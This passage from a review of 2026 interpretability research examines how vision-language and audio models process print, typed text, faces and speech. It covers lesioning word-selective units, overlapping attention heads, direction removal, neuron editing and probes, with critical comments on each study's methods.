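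They also gave the model 12 visual puzzles, in which it had to complete a pattern of shapes, and a test in which it matched a typed sentence to one of two pictures. As a control, they disabled the same number of random units in each layer. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percent.

| Units disabled | Real word or not? | Visual puzzles | Matching a sentence to a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
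| Word-selective | −32 | No significant change | +10 |
| Random, same layers | −21 | −21 | −13 |

Damaging random units impaired reading about two-thirds as much as damaging the word-selective ones. The two sets differed more in their effects on the puzzles and the sentence test, which only random damage impaired. Random damage affected reading and the puzzles equally, which makes it less likely that reading is simply the most fragile of the three abilities. But with only 12 puzzles, a single answer changes the score by more than 8 percentage points. Honarmand and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with different samples of the localizer pictures, but this does not make up for the small number of puzzles.

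The damage may also have affected the model's knowledge of which strings are words, rather than its ability to read. In several of the published errors, the damaged model copied the letters correctly and then misjudged the string. Shown "hus", it replied that "hus" was an English noun for a type of edible corn. Typing the same strings instead of showing pictures of them would test this. If the model still made the mistakes, the units would support its knowledge of words in general rather than its processing of print. Other replies were blank or meaningless, which suggests some broader damage as well.

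The reverse dissociation remains untested because the researchers did not disable any units selected for visual reasoning. The closest result comes from disabling word-selective units in other parts of the model: the vision encoder, the connection between the encoder and the decoder, and the decoder's attention layers. In each case, puzzle scores fell faster than reading scores, but the researchers had chosen all of these units for their response to words. Topo-Omni's region for printed words is also in its vision encoder, so it may not be specific to reading either.

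A second model, Pixtral-12B, also lost accuracy on the reading test without a significant change on the puzzles. A third, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, could not provide a useful comparison because it solved 16.67 percent of the puzzles before any damage, which is below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

### Copying print and copying type

Attention heads show a different pattern from these word-selective units. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2-VL-2B transcribes a page. For each character the model wrote correctly, they checked which heads attended most to that character's place in the image. Separately, they hid a sentence in a long typed passage, asked the model to retrieve it, and checked which heads attended most to each word as the model copied it.

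The decoder has 336 heads. The top 20 for transcribing printed text and the top 20 for copying typed text had 13 in common, whereas two random sets of 20 would share about one. The typed-text heads also shared 17 with the top 20 for printed tables and 15 with the top 20 for printed formulas.

Disabling either set impaired both tasks. Disabling the heads for typed text raised the error score for transcribing print from 0.11 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is the worst. With the heads for printed text disabled, the model recovered 36 percent of the hidden typed sentence, down from 91 percent. Disabling the shared heads did not impair the model's ability to identify objects in a picture significantly more than disabling random heads in the same layers, so the shared heads were not needed for all vision.

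Huangfu and colleagues also tested what information the shared heads pass on. They made pairs of images that differed in one character. They kept each head's attention fixed from the first image and replaced only the content it collected from that character's position with the content from the second image. This moved the model's preference towards the second character by 4.5 units on its internal scale, compared with 0.7 when they made the same replacement in random heads. So the shared heads carry information about which character is there, as well as attending to its position.

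The separation was slightly clearer in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. For running text, its two sets of 20 heads still shared 15. But disabling 27 heads for printed text left the model's recovery of the typed sentence at 97 percent, while disabling 27 heads for typed text raised its transcription error from 0.01 to 0.17. Two sets of heads can therefore overlap heavily and still have unequal effects on each other's task.

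These findings are compatible with those of the dyslexia experiment, because a model could use the same attention heads to fetch printed and typed words but different neurons to process them. The tasks also differ, since a model can copy "hus" perfectly without being able to classify it as a word or a non-word.

### Removing the directions for print

A third method removes directions in a model's activity instead of heads or neurons. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, took photographs that contained signs, labels or screens and made copies with the writing painted out. They subtracted a model's activity for each copy from its activity for the original, found the directions along which these differences varied most, and removed those directions while the model answered questions.

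In Qwen3-VL-4B, removal from layer 18 of 36 lowered accuracy on questions about the writing in images by up to 69.6 percentage points. The layers where removal most impaired reading depended on the model's design. They were near the middle in Qwen3-VL, which feeds image information into several decoder layers. In Phi-4-Multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B, which receive the whole image at the start, they were early layers. The table gives accuracy before and after removal on three tests that do not focus on reading.

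| Model | Counting objects | Spatial relations | General questions about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

Steinberg and Gal suggest that reading competes with counting for space in Qwen3-VL-4B, and that the model's processing of print is relatively separate. The first row makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it shows the most favourable of 12 versions they tried on the same tests. Removing five directions from layer 18 alone lowered accuracy on the general questions by 13 points. The intervention that had worked well in the 4B model also lowered accuracy on those questions by 14 points in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B.

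InternVL's collapse is also hard to interpret. Print and other visual details may share directions in its early layers. But the researchers removed the directions at every position, including those of the typed question, so the removal may also have interfered with how the model processed the question. Removing the directions only at the picture's positions would distinguish between these explanations.

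### One fact reached by name or by picture

A model can retrieve a fact about someone from either a typed name or a photograph. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons involved in each case. They asked for the same fact in three ways: with a typed name and no picture, with a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the photo", and with both the picture and the name. They scored each neuron by how much its activity supported the answer word and selected the highest-scoring 50, 100 or 1,000.

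In InstructBLIP, the neurons selected for the name and for the picture overlapped by 0.018 among the top 50 and 0.022 among the top 1,000. The neurons selected for the picture alone overlapped by about 0.930 with those selected for the picture and name together. Adding a name to a picture therefore changed few of the selected neurons, while adding a picture to a name replaced almost all of them. The separation was weaker in Qwen-VL, where the name and picture neurons overlapped by about 0.3.

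The answer word was the same in all three cases, so neurons that help produce it should have increased the overlap, which makes the low figures more striking. But some neurons may become active whenever there is a picture, whoever is in it. Measuring the overlap between the neurons for pictures of different people would show how many depend on who is pictured.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models keep knowledge in separate pathways for each modality, which would resemble the explanation that modal aphasia comes from having two separate memories. Their editing experiment suggests that the pathways are not completely separate. They adjusted the output weights of one set of neurons at a time until the model gave a new answer, then asked about the fact both with and without a picture. The table gives the percentage of questions that received the new answer.

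| Model | Neurons edited | Typed question only | Question with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Name | 88.71 | 60.70 |
| InstructBLIP | Picture | 86.72 | 84.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Name | 65.94 | 25.83 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Picture | 63.88 | 88.52 |

If the picture neurons and the name neurons held independent copies of the same fact, editing one set should not have changed the answers that depend on the other. In InstructBLIP, where the two sets hardly overlapped, editing only the picture neurons changed 87 percent of the answers to typed questions. The best evidence for separation is in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where editing the name neurons changed only 26 percent of the answers to questions with a picture.

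The edits also changed answers to unrelated questions. After edits to InstructBLIP's picture neurons, its answers to these questions had an average similarity of only about 0.46 to the originals, where 1 means no change. Some of the apparent transfer between name and picture could therefore come from the new answer spreading indiscriminately.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

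Most of the comparisons between speech and text assume that a model uses the information researchers can find in its activity. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, tested this at the adapter, another name for the projection between an encoder and the decoder. For Qwen2-Audio, Billa found the directions along which these vectors varied most and calculated for each

alignment = variance of typed text along the direction ÷ variance of sound along the direction.

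A score near 1 means that typed text varies about as much as sound along that direction, so the decoder was trained on plenty of such variation. Billa called a direction modality-specific if it scored below 0.5 and text-aligned otherwise, then removed five of each kind. The loss in the table measures how badly the model predicts the expected text, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Directions removed from Qwen2-Audio | Share of the adapter's variance (%) | Change in loss (%) |
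|---|---|---|
| 5 modality-specific | 97.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 text-aligned | 1.8 | +1.0 |
| 5 random | 0.1 | +0.2 |

Removing almost all of the variation in the sound improved the model's performance by a tiny but consistent amount across the 200 test examples, while removing less than a fiftieth of it made performance worse. Billa calls the general problem "modality collapse", in which the information reaches the decoder but the decoder can't make good use of it.

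The effect was larger in a vision model whose encoder had learned from images without text. Removing 53 modality-specific directions, which accounted for 71 percent of the variance, lowered its loss by 11.1 percent. But removing 53 random directions also lowered the loss, by 5.1 percent, so part of the improvement did not depend on which directions Billa chose.

These results suggest that tests which only read information out of a model can mislead. Measures such as cosine similarity give most weight to the largest differences in activity, and in Qwen2-Audio those differences contributed almost nothing to predicting the text. Two inputs could therefore score as very different even though the decoder treats them alike, or as similar even though they differ in the small part of the activity that the decoder uses.

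A successful probe can mislead in the same way. Billa tested Ultravox on recordings of six emotions. A probe on the decoder's last layer identified the emotion 55.7 percent of the time, but the model answered correctly only 17.3 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Billa then trained a small set of added weights in the decoder to name emotions, leaving the audio encoder and adapter unchanged. The model's accuracy rose to 61.8 percent, while the probe's rose only to 63.2 percent. Most of the readable information was already there before the training, but the model had not been using it to answer.

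The same caution applies to the speaker directions found in speech encoders. If a decoder never used the speaker information, removing it would not change the model's answers, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model recognises voices in some other way.

The choice of task matters just as much when researchers do intervene. A model can predict the words in a recording without using information about the speaker's identity or mood, so removing that information may not change a loss based on words. Billa's five directions might be unnecessary for transcription but essential for recognising a voice. To find out, researchers could remove them and test whether Qwen2-Audio can still identify whether two recordings have the same speaker, provided that the unmodified model can do so.
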